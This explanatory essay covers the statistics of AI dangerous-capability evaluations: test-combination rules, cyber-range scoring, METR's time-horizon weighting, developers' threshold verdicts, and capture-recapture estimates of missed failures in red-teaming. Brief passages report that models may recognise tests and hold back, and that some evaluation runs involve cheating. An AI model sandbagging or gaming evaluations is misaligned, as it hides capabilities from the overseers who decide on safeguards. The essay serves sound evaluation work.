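The verdict depends on a *capability threshold*, the level of skill at which the developer treats the model as dangerous and has to act. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain that the threshold can be a test score, a count of flaws found from a known list, or a description such as "high-school level". They want developers to agree on the threshold while designing the tests, to avoid arguing about it after the results are in.

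Missing a real capability is usually the worse mistake, because the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. But false alarms also do harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests lead to unnecessary restrictions, and that people may no longer trust the tests when a real danger appears.

### Any, all or some of the tests

Suppose a developer runs five tests for one capability. Each has a 5% chance of triggering if the capability is absent and an 80% chance if it is present. The table compares four rules, first for tests whose errors are independent and then for five copies of one test, which always agree.

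| The threshold counts as crossed if | False alarms, independent | Detection, independent | False alarms, copies | Detection, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any test triggers | 22.6% | 99.97% | 5% | 80% |
| at least two trigger | 2.3% | 99.3% | 5% | 80% |
| at least three trigger | 0.12% | 94.2% | 5% | 80% |
| all five trigger | 0.00003% | 32.8% | 5% | 80% |

If the five tests are copies of one another, the choice of rule makes no difference. If their errors are independent, requiring all five to trigger misses two out of three real capabilities, which is hard to defend when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Requiring only one to trigger misses almost nothing, but it flags more than one in five harmless models.

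Requiring two triggers is often a good compromise. If one model in ten has the capability, the "any" rule is better only if a miss is more than about 290 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for biological weapons, but probably not for most other capabilities.

Real sets of tests fall between the two extremes. Suppose three of the five tests are copies of one another and the other two are independent. A majority rule then gives the same verdict as the copied test alone, and the two independent tests never change it. If the copied test triggers, at least three of the five tests trigger, which is a majority. If it doesn't, at most two can trigger.

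Tests that look different can also miss a capability for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. If there is a 10% chance that a model holds back on every test, the chance of detection can't exceed 90%, even with a hundred tests and the "any" rule.

These rules apply to several tests of one capability. How to combine results for different capabilities depends on how the harm would come about. Gekker and colleagues note that most threats require several capabilities, or can follow more than one path. A model acting alone needs every skill that a path requires, so "all" is the natural rule for the skills within a path. It needs only one path to do the damage, so "any" is the natural rule across paths. But "all" is too lenient if the attacker is a person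 who already has some of the skills and needs the model only for the rest.

### Showing that capabilities are absent

Developers often want to claim that a model has none of the capabilities on a list. They can support this claim only if every test shows that its capability is absent. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, for the same reason that a claim about every category didn't need a correction.

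Statisticians call this the *intersection–union* argument. The null hypothesis, that at least one capability on the list is present, is the union of smaller hypotheses, one for each capability. The developer rejects it only at the intersection of the individual rejections, when every test rejects its own hypothesis. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its capability, and one capability really is present. The developer falsely claims that none is present only if that capability's test wrongly clears it and all the other tests clear theirs too. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many tests there are and however much they overlap.

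For example, a developer might treat a capability as present if the model succeeds in at least 10% of independent attempts. If the model fails 29 attempts in a row, the developer can reject that rate at the 5% level, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With five capabilities, the developer needs 29 attempts at each. A Bonferroni correction would raise this to 44 attempts at each without any benefit.

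The drawback is that a safe model can easily fail. If its true success rate is 1% on each capability, it has a 75% chance of finishing one of these tests without a success, but only a 23% chance of doing so on all five. Longer tests solve this problem. With 100 attempts per capability, the developer can allow up to four successes and still keep the chance of wrongly clearing a capability below 5%. The same safe model would then pass all five tests about 98% of the time.

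The argument doesn't hold if a developer runs several tests of one capability and relies on the most reassuring result. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance that at least one does so is 22.6%. The argument also doesn't cover capabilities that aren't on the list, and it fails if the tests are too weak to bring out what the model can do.

Some developers have taken precautions when tests found no clear evidence of a dangerous capability but could not show that it was absent. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

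### Overlap inside one task

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In many of them, a model has to complete a series of steps in order. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The institute reports the average number of steps each model completes.

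A model that gets stuck at step 5 never tries the remaining 27 steps, so the 32 steps are not separate tests. Suppose step 5 stops half of all runs and no other step stops any. Each run then completes either 4 steps or 32, and the average is 18. A reader might conclude from that average that the model is mediocre at every step, although it has trouble with only one.

Evaluators can also easily get the margin of error wrong. If they treat the steps in ten runs as 320 separate trials, the share of steps completed has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 14 points if they treat each run as one observation.

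Progress can also look very different when measured by average steps completed rather than by full completions. The table assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A developer who looks only at completed runs would see almost nothing at first and then a sudden jump. The average gives an earlier warning, so it is worth reporting despite its faults. Evaluators can make it more useful by recording how many runs reached each step and how many of those passed it. In the example with one hard step, these counts would show the problem at step 5. Evaluators can also start some runs after that step to find out whether the model can do the rest.

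An early success can also inflate the count. If one discovery leads directly to the next seven steps, the model is credited with eight milestones for one piece of work. Evaluators who want to count skills should score all eight as a single point.

Other tests award a point for finding a *flag*, a hidden piece of text that proves the model has completed the task. The flag doesn't show how the model did it. If there are three routes to the flag and the model has an independent 40% chance of finding each one, it will get the flag 78% of the time. An unintended shortcut also earns the point, even if it doesn't use the skill the evaluators wanted to test. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* gives the limitations of flag-based tests as part of the reason the institute moved to ranges.

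Full completions are easier to interpret, but there are usually few of them. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 runs between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much 18% of the time. The result is weak evidence of improvement, especially if evaluators test every new version and report the best. It is much better evidence that the model can complete the range.

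### Weighting related tasks

Separate tasks can overlap too. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need to complete tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

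In a March 2026 description of its method, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to 20 somewhat similar tasks. Each task in a family of size m gets a weight of 1/√m, so tasks in larger families have less influence individually. A task on its own has a weight of 1. Each task in a family of four has a weight of 0.5, for a family total of 2, and each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 0.25, for a family total of 4.

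Square-root weighting is a compromise. The family of 16 would count 16 times as much as a single task if every task had equal weight, and only as much as a single task if every family did. The square root suits tasks whose results are moderately correlated. The average is most precise when each family's total weight is its effective sample size, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks in the family and ρ is the correlation between their results. This equals √m when ρ is 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.2 for a family of 16. If the tasks are more strongly correlated than that, large families still have too much influence.

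METR also resamples whole task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, to calculate its margins of error. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

A few tasks outside any large family can also have a big effect. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to about seven. Nearly all the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may just be good at optimisation, which all five tasks involve. Judging by their labels, each RE-Bench task is its own family and has full weight. If so, family weighting does not prevent one skill from being counted five times.

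Repeated runs of the same task add less information than their number suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task. In its GPT-5 example, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks average a 50% success rate, six runs of one task have an effective sample size of at most 1.4.

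Evaluators also cannot create a long task by joining short ones. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or models could work on them in parallel. In a genuinely long task, such as debugging a complex system, each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier ones.

Better models make this scoring harder because they fail fewer tasks. By May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

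### How developers reach a verdict

OpenAI has an either-or rule for its highest level of hacking risk, which it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

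Meeting any one of the conditions is enough, but the first is demanding. Success on one system, or with only minor flaws, wouldn't satisfy it. The definition doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how often the model has to succeed, so experts have to judge whether the results of repeated runs meet the condition.

OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. This is a cautious use of the threshold, because the company treats doubt as a reason to act. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level lower.

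OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog, compares this with 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. All three measure much the same skill, so counting them as three independent signs of danger would be a mistake. If the limit were 50%, a rule that needs only one score above it would trigger, but a rule that needs all three above it wouldn't.

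The scores differ so much that their average, about 60%, isn't useful either. The model may have learned about older flaws during training, a problem Gekker and colleagues describe, or the newer flaws may be harder. The rebuilt test is better evidence of how the model would deal with flaws it hasn't seen.

The security company Irregular tested separate skills in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol in one category and clearly higher in another.

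| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

With a limit of 80% in every category, an "any" rule would flag both models and an "all" rule would flag neither, so neither rule would show that the newer model had improved. Irregular instead judged overall that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

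Capability tests should also stay separate from tests of safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate measures how hard it is for users to get that help, and a model's dangerous capabilities can grow even as its refusals improve. OpenAI also describes a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before staff use it internally, however well it scores on other tests.

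Google DeepMind's published approach is closer to a numerical rule. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the company chooses tasks that represent the skills needed for misuse and links each capability threshold to a measurable score. If a model scores below that level, the company can argue that the model cannot cause the harm and needs no safeguards against it. If the model has the capability, red teams test the safeguards with extra advantages, because real attackers may try much harder.

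A score of this kind still depends on judgement, but developers make that judgement earlier, when they choose the tasks. If half of the tasks need the same skill, half the score depends on that skill. An average can also hide a dangerous strength if the model fails unrelated tasks.

No single score is enough to measure AI's ability to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on expert judgement and extensive access to the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR counted related pieces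 of evidence more than once.

### Twelve successes on one network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest cyber range the institute had built by December 2026. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones, and the institute didn't plant a way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path on their own.

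GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

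The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Thesis9 rightly cautions that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is reasonable if the model didn't cause the fault. Excluding it gives 11 out of 11, while counting it as a failure would give 11 out of 12, or 92%. The difference hardly matters here, but evaluators should decide in advance how to treat interrupted runs, since a model might sometimes cause the crash.

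Repeated success shows that the model wasn't just lucky. If runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 give an exact 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. Reliability also makes attacks cheaper. If only one run in ten had worked, an attacker would have needed about ten runs per success, which would have cost roughly $500 even at the fastest run's price.

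More runs on Zero Energy provide very little evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs share whatever is unusual about it. For estimating the share of similar networks that the model could break into, the test counts as one success on one network, which gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%. Breaking into twelve different networks once each would have given 74% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't narrow the interval either, since it attacked the same network.

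Repetition also can't correct for the setup error, which affected all the runs. The error's effect depends on which steps it let the models skip. In a chain of 32 steps with a 95% chance of passing each, skipping the first five would raise the completion rate only from 19% to 25%. But if one of the skipped steps would have stopped half the runs, skipping it would double the rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that this wasn't enough by itself, but the newer models might still have needed it. A few runs with the setup corrected would be more informative than another 12 with the error.

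Evaluators should group successful runs by route, as they would group hits by underlying failure, because the number of routes matters more for repairs than the number of runs. If all 12 runs exploited the same weakness, one repair might stop them all, whereas if they exploited several, the network would have more serious problems.

The result applies mainly to the second condition of OpenAI's Critical level, on new attacks against well-protected targets, because one simulated network can't show that a model can defeat many real systems. It also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. Both may be right, since Zero Energy had stronger controls than earlier ranges but no active defenders. If a rule depends on the word "hardened", testers need a shared definition of it.

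Britain's National Cyber Security Centre isn't waiting for a formal verdict. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This is sensible, because defenders can take precautions on much weaker evidence than a formal verdict requires.

### Fixed rules or expert judgement

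The case for fixed rules is that developers have strong commercial reasons to explain away a bad result. If a model triggers a test the week before its release, someone will probably find a flaw in the test. Gekker and colleagues argue that disagreements do much less damage during test design than during the final assessment. Outsiders can also check a fixed rule by comparing the results with the limit, whereas METR's readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

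But a fixed rule keeps counting a test after people know it is faulty. It would treat ExploitBench and its rebuilt version as two separate signs of danger and ignore the extra access in the Zero Energy test. It also can't respond to something its designers didn't foresee, such as a model that appears to recognise the tests.

Letting evaluators dismiss triggered tests is riskiest when one decision covers all the tests. Suppose a developer uses five independent tests with an "any" rule. If evaluators wrongly dismiss 30% of genuine triggers, judging each test independently, detection falls only from 99.97% to 98.4%. If they instead make one decision about the whole set, with the same 30% chance of wrongly dismissing it, detection falls to 70%.

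A fixed rule with limited room for judgement is probably better. Before testing, developers can decide which tests belong together and what would make a test invalid. Experts can then raise an alarm even if no test has triggered, but if they dismiss a test that did trigger, they should have to repair it and run it again. This will cause some extra false alarms and delays, which is acceptable when missing a dangerous capability could be very harmful.

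METR already combines the two approaches when it scores individual runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs before METR applies its formula. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, since a model that runs out may fail a task it could have completed. Both checks are important because if evaluators looked only for undeserved successes, every correction would make the model appear safer.

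## What duplicates reveal about failures not yet found

Repeated findings can also help testers estimate how many failures they have missed. If two testers working independently keep finding the same failures, few others probably remain, but if their findings rarely overlap, there are probably many more to find.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a later catch has marks, they probably marked about 40% of the lake's fish the first time. This method is called *capture–recapture*, and it also works for failures.

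Suppose one tester finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30, or 40%. If that tester also found 40% of all the failures, the total is 20/0.4 = 50. This simple estimate tends to be too high when there are few matches, and it doesn't work at all when there are none. Statisticians therefore often use Chapman's version, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

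(30 + 1)(20 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1 = 49.

The testers have seen 38 different failures, so about 11 remain. The standard error is about 6, so the lists are consistent with anything from zero to about 24 remaining failures.

The estimate depends heavily on the rule for merging findings. If the testers describe the same failures differently and only six of the 12 matches are recognised, the number of failures counted rises from 38 to 44, but the estimated total rises from 49 to 92. Wrongly matching three extra pairs would lower the estimated total to about 40.

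Missed matches are common. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 48 crash reports came from ten known flaws. Matching the reports by the functions running at the time of the crash would have produced a count of 20. In Japan AISI's *AI Experiment Notes*, three models searched the same code and listed 15, 13 and 13 problems. The first list was longer partly because that model reported similar problems separately for each place they occurred.

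Chapman's estimate also requires the two testers to be independent. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of a model and supporting software twice each on one product's code and, after review, counted 265 distinct security weaknesses. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found an average of 121 per run and 160 in the two runs together, so 82 appeared in both. Treating the runs as two independent testers gives an estimate of at most 178 weaknesses in total, but the other models found 105 that GLM-5.3 missed both times. The estimate is too low because a model's second run misses many of the same weaknesses as its first.

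### The chance that the next failure is new

Testers with only one record can use how often each failure appears in it to estimate the chance that the next hit will show a new failure. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of failures seen exactly once divided by the number of hits.

The problem is older than software testing. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) recounts how the naturalist Alexander Corbet came home in the early 1940s from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. I.J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking codes in the Second World War.

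Removing each hit in turn and checking whether its failure appears elsewhere in the record shows why the estimate works. If the failure doesn't appear elsewhere, that hit would have been a discovery, so the discoveries are exactly the failures seen once.

Suppose 50 hits include 12 different failures. Five failures appear once, two appear twice, one appears three times, and the other four account for the remaining 38 hits. The chance that the next hit is a new failure is about 5/50, or 10%.

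If somebody deletes the repeats before applying the formula, the record contains 12 hits and the result is 12/12, or 100%, because each failure appears only once. Testers should therefore group hits from the same failure but keep the number of hits in each group. A bug bounty that accepts only the first report of each flaw loses those counts.

Eriksson distinguishes the chance that the next observation is new from both the number of new kinds a further search will find and the total number that exist. The same 50 hits give a different estimate for each.

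| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the next hit show a new failure? | 5/50 | 10% chance |
| How many new failures will 25 more hits show? | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5² × 2 + 0.5³ × 1 | about 2 |
| How many failures haven't appeared yet? | (5 × 4)/(2 × (2 + 1)) | at least about 3 |

The second row uses the Good–Toulmin estimator, in which 0.5 means the extra testing is half as long as the original test. The estimator becomes unreliable if the extra testing is longer than the original test. The third row uses an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, which compares the number of failures seen once with the number seen twice.

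All three answers can be far off in a small test. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) proves that the Good–Turing estimate has a mean squared error of at most 5/(n − 2) for n independent draws from an unchanging source. The paper also cites a tighter limit of 1/n, which makes the typical error at most about 14 percentage points for 50 hits and about 3 for 1,000.

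In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model the same question 15 times and got six different answers, three of which appeared only once. The estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% they assumed was the true chance. If one of those three had repeated an earlier answer, the estimate would have been only 13%.

In the example test, six failures appear once among 24 hits, so the formula gives 6/24, or 25%. This figure isn't a valid estimate, because the testers fixed the number of prompts at ten per template, so the hits aren't random draws from the successful attacks that people might try. With 50 successful prompts from template A instead of ten, the formula would give 6/64, or 9%.

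It makes more sense to treat each template as one draw. Six of the 20 templates show a failure that no other template shows, so a new template with ten prompts would have about a 6/20, or 30%, chance of showing a new failure. This estimate assumes that the testers thought of the templates independently. Even if they did, the typical error could be as large as 22 percentage points with only 20 draws.

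### Three models search the same code

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The three models searched three widely used open-source projects and reported 446 potential flaws, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). Echo then removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that attackers couldn't reach, according to Mitchell's *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026). Of the 121 issues left, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

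Echo sells a service that searches code with several models, so it benefits from the conclusion that one model isn't enough. It also hasn't named the projects because their developers are still dealing with the flaws, so outsiders can't check the results yet.

Chao's method has a version for several lists, with a correction for small-sample bias. If t is the number of lists, Q₁ the number of issues on exactly one list and Q₂ the number on exactly two, the estimated number of missing issues is

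((t − 1)/t) × Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/(2(Q₂ + 1)).

For Echo's results, that is (2/3) × (100 × 99)/(2 × 21) = 157. Adding the 121 known issues gives about 278, so the three models together would have found less than half of the issues.

On average, each of the three models found 33 issues that the other two missed. A fourth model of similar ability would probably add somewhat fewer than 33, because an issue would count as new only if all three earlier models had missed it, not just two.

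The lack of overlap doesn't prove that the models have very different abilities. Each model ran only once per project (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*), and a model's results can vary a lot between runs. When Contrast Security, another security vendor, ran one AI scanner three times on the same code, the scanner reproduced only 17% of its own findings (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). Running the same model again might therefore also have added many issues.

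The share of issues that only one model finds also depends on the number of searches. It was 83% in Echo's study but 14% in Galea Curmi and Wilde's, where 48 runs gave each weakness many more chances to be found again.

### How false positives inflate the estimate

A false report usually comes from only one model, so it adds to Q₁, which the formula roughly squares. In *Snyk VulnBench JavaScript 1.0*, a study of repeated scans, 134 of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's conventional scanner appeared in all five identical runs, while 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared in only one. This suggests that doubtful reports are common among findings seen once, though some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws the scanner missed.

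Echo's 121 issues still contained false positives. The models had rated 55 of the issues as high or critical, and Smith reports that 13 of those didn't work at all when Echo tried to exploit them. If each of the 13 was found by only one model, removing them would lower the estimated total from 278 to about 227. If the same share of the other 66 issues were also false, and each was again found by only one model, the estimate would fall to about 171.

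These corrections are uncertain because GLM-5.3, one of the models in the comparison, wrote the test exploits. Some of the 13 flaws may be real but beyond its ability to exploit.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a flaw is real. All three models reported eight of the same potential flaws, but only one survived Echo's filtering. Testers should check shared findings as well as those reported only once before they calculate an estimate.

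### Why there may be more than the estimate

Chao's formula is accurate on average, apart from a small correction, if all failures are equally easy to find and the lists are independent. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each of three testers has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. On average, 37.5 failures appear on only one list, 37.5 on two and 12.5 on all three, while the testers miss 12.5. Without the small-sample correction, the formula also gives (2/3) × 37.5²/(2 × 37.5) = 12.5 missed failures.

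If there are also 100 failures that each tester has only a 1% chance of finding, the testers will miss about 97 of them, bringing the total missed to about 110. The formula gives only 15, because the hard failures barely change the counts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, differences in difficulty can only make the formula's result too low on average, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound.

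Chao's method can give an estimate far below the true number of unseen answers. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, the model was assumed to have 21 possible answers it hadn't yet given, each with a 1% chance of appearing, and the method estimated 2.25.

Echo's counts are consistent with each AI model having about a one in six chance of finding any given issue. At that rate, all three models would be expected to find about 1.3 issues in common, which is close to Echo's reported count of one. But the counts would look almost the same if the code also contained hundreds of flaws that none of these models can find.

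The estimate can also be too high if testers specialise. Suppose three testers each search a different third of a program, and each finds all 40 failures there. Together they have found all 120 failures, but because their findings don't overlap, the formula gives a total of 4,880. This may have happened to a lesser extent in Echo's study. Its researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 missed one flaw because it never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read that part but was looking for another kind of attack. The 278 is therefore a lower bound only if the issues are real and the models didn't systematically search different parts of the code.

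Kim and colleagues' Windows study allows a partial check, because the researchers kept searching. Seven models found 70 different flaws that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later, and 54 of these were found by only one model. The paper doesn't report how many flaws exactly two models found, but its totals imply at most 11. With that limit, Chao's formula gives a total of at least 172. When the researchers ran the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, again with several sets of tools, the number of known flaws rose from 70 to 146, which confirmed that many had remained, as the formula indicated.

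The study also had a list of 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed during those nine months. The seven models had found only 58 of them, or 25%. If they also found 25% of the flaws that Microsoft hadn't fixed, the 70 they found imply about 275 in total. This is capture–recapture again, with Microsoft's repairs as the second list. The estimate is probably too low if the same flaws are easy for both Microsoft and the models to find.

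### Estimating what software tests have missed

Software engineers have used capture–recapture to compare the defect lists of several people inspecting the same program. Marcel Böhme later applied species-discovery methods to fuzzers, which are programs that feed software malformed inputs. He treated each test input as an animal caught by an ecologist and each bug as a species. The Good–Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the risk that a fuzzer has missed a bug, which helps developers decide when to stop testing.

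*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate how likely a user is to meet a defect that nobody found in testing. That probability can matter more than the number of defects, since ten bugs behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. If each report records one user's encounter with a defect, the estimate is again the number of defects seen exactly once divided by the number of reports.

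A fuzzer's results show how likely that fuzzer is to find something new, which may have little to do with what users experience. Similarly, a red team's record shows how likely the team is to find a new failure with its current methods, but real attackers may use other methods.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a particular test. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and drew 25 encounters at a time. The average estimate was 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of the simulations. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%.

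A developer who needs a reliable limit should therefore add a margin to the estimate. Under the 1/n limit that Chatterjee and colleagues cite, the estimate has less than a 5% chance of being off by more than ten percentage points after 2,000 independent encounters. An estimate of zero also needs a margin, as a test without hits does, because it means only that every known failure has appeared at least twice.

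### When the assumptions fail in red-teaming

Red-teamers often learn from the same published attacks, and models used for red-teaming often learn from similar data. They therefore tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones, which makes the estimated total number of failures too low, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a system is safe. Once testers have ruled out unrecognized duplicates, false positives and a division of work among themselves, a high estimate is a more useful warning.

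For the same reason, testers can run out of ideas while there are still failures to find. In the last third of their token budgets in the Windows study, Grok 4.7 found only one more flaw and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only two, while GPT-6 Sol found 43 more. Anyone who relied on either of the first two models might have wrongly concluded that the search was nearly complete.

Adaptive search can distort the Good–Turing estimate in either direction. In the example with 50 hits, a tester who gets another 50 by rewording one successful attack lowers the estimate from 10% to 5% without learning anything about other failures. If testers instead move on as soon as an attack works, there are fewer repeats and the estimate is too high.

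Counting campaigns instead of hits reduces this problem. Eriksson similarly argues that butterfly collectors often catch several of one species together, so it is more reasonable to treat each day's catch as independent than each butterfly. If six failures each appear in only one of ten separate campaigns, the next campaign should find about 0.6 new failures on average. This estimate would still be too low if testers shared ideas between campaigns.

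Difficulty also varies greatly within a system. Kim and colleagues found that three Windows components that read disk images accounted for 75% of the models' findings. In those components, about 33 of every 1,000 functions that at least one model inspected contained a reported flaw, compared with about three per 1,000 elsewhere. Testers can make a separate estimate for each part of a system or type of attack, if each has enough findings. This accounts for some of the differences in difficulty, but it can't reveal failures that no tester can find.

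Repairing failures between two testers' runs can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a system has 50 failures and the first tester finds 30. Developers repair 20 of these before the second tester starts. The second tester then finds 40% of the remaining 30, or 12 failures, including four that the first tester also found. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 80 because it counts the repaired failures as misses, although the second tester had no chance to find them. Both testers should work on the same version of the system.

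A repair can also expose failures that nobody could reach before. If an agent always stops at a faulty login step, testers can't see what it would do afterwards. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that failures hidden behind an undiscovered one add nothing to the current risk, because a user has to encounter that one first. But once developers repair a known failure, everyone who used to stop there can go further. The old risk estimate doesn't cover what they will find, so testers need to collect new data on the repaired system.
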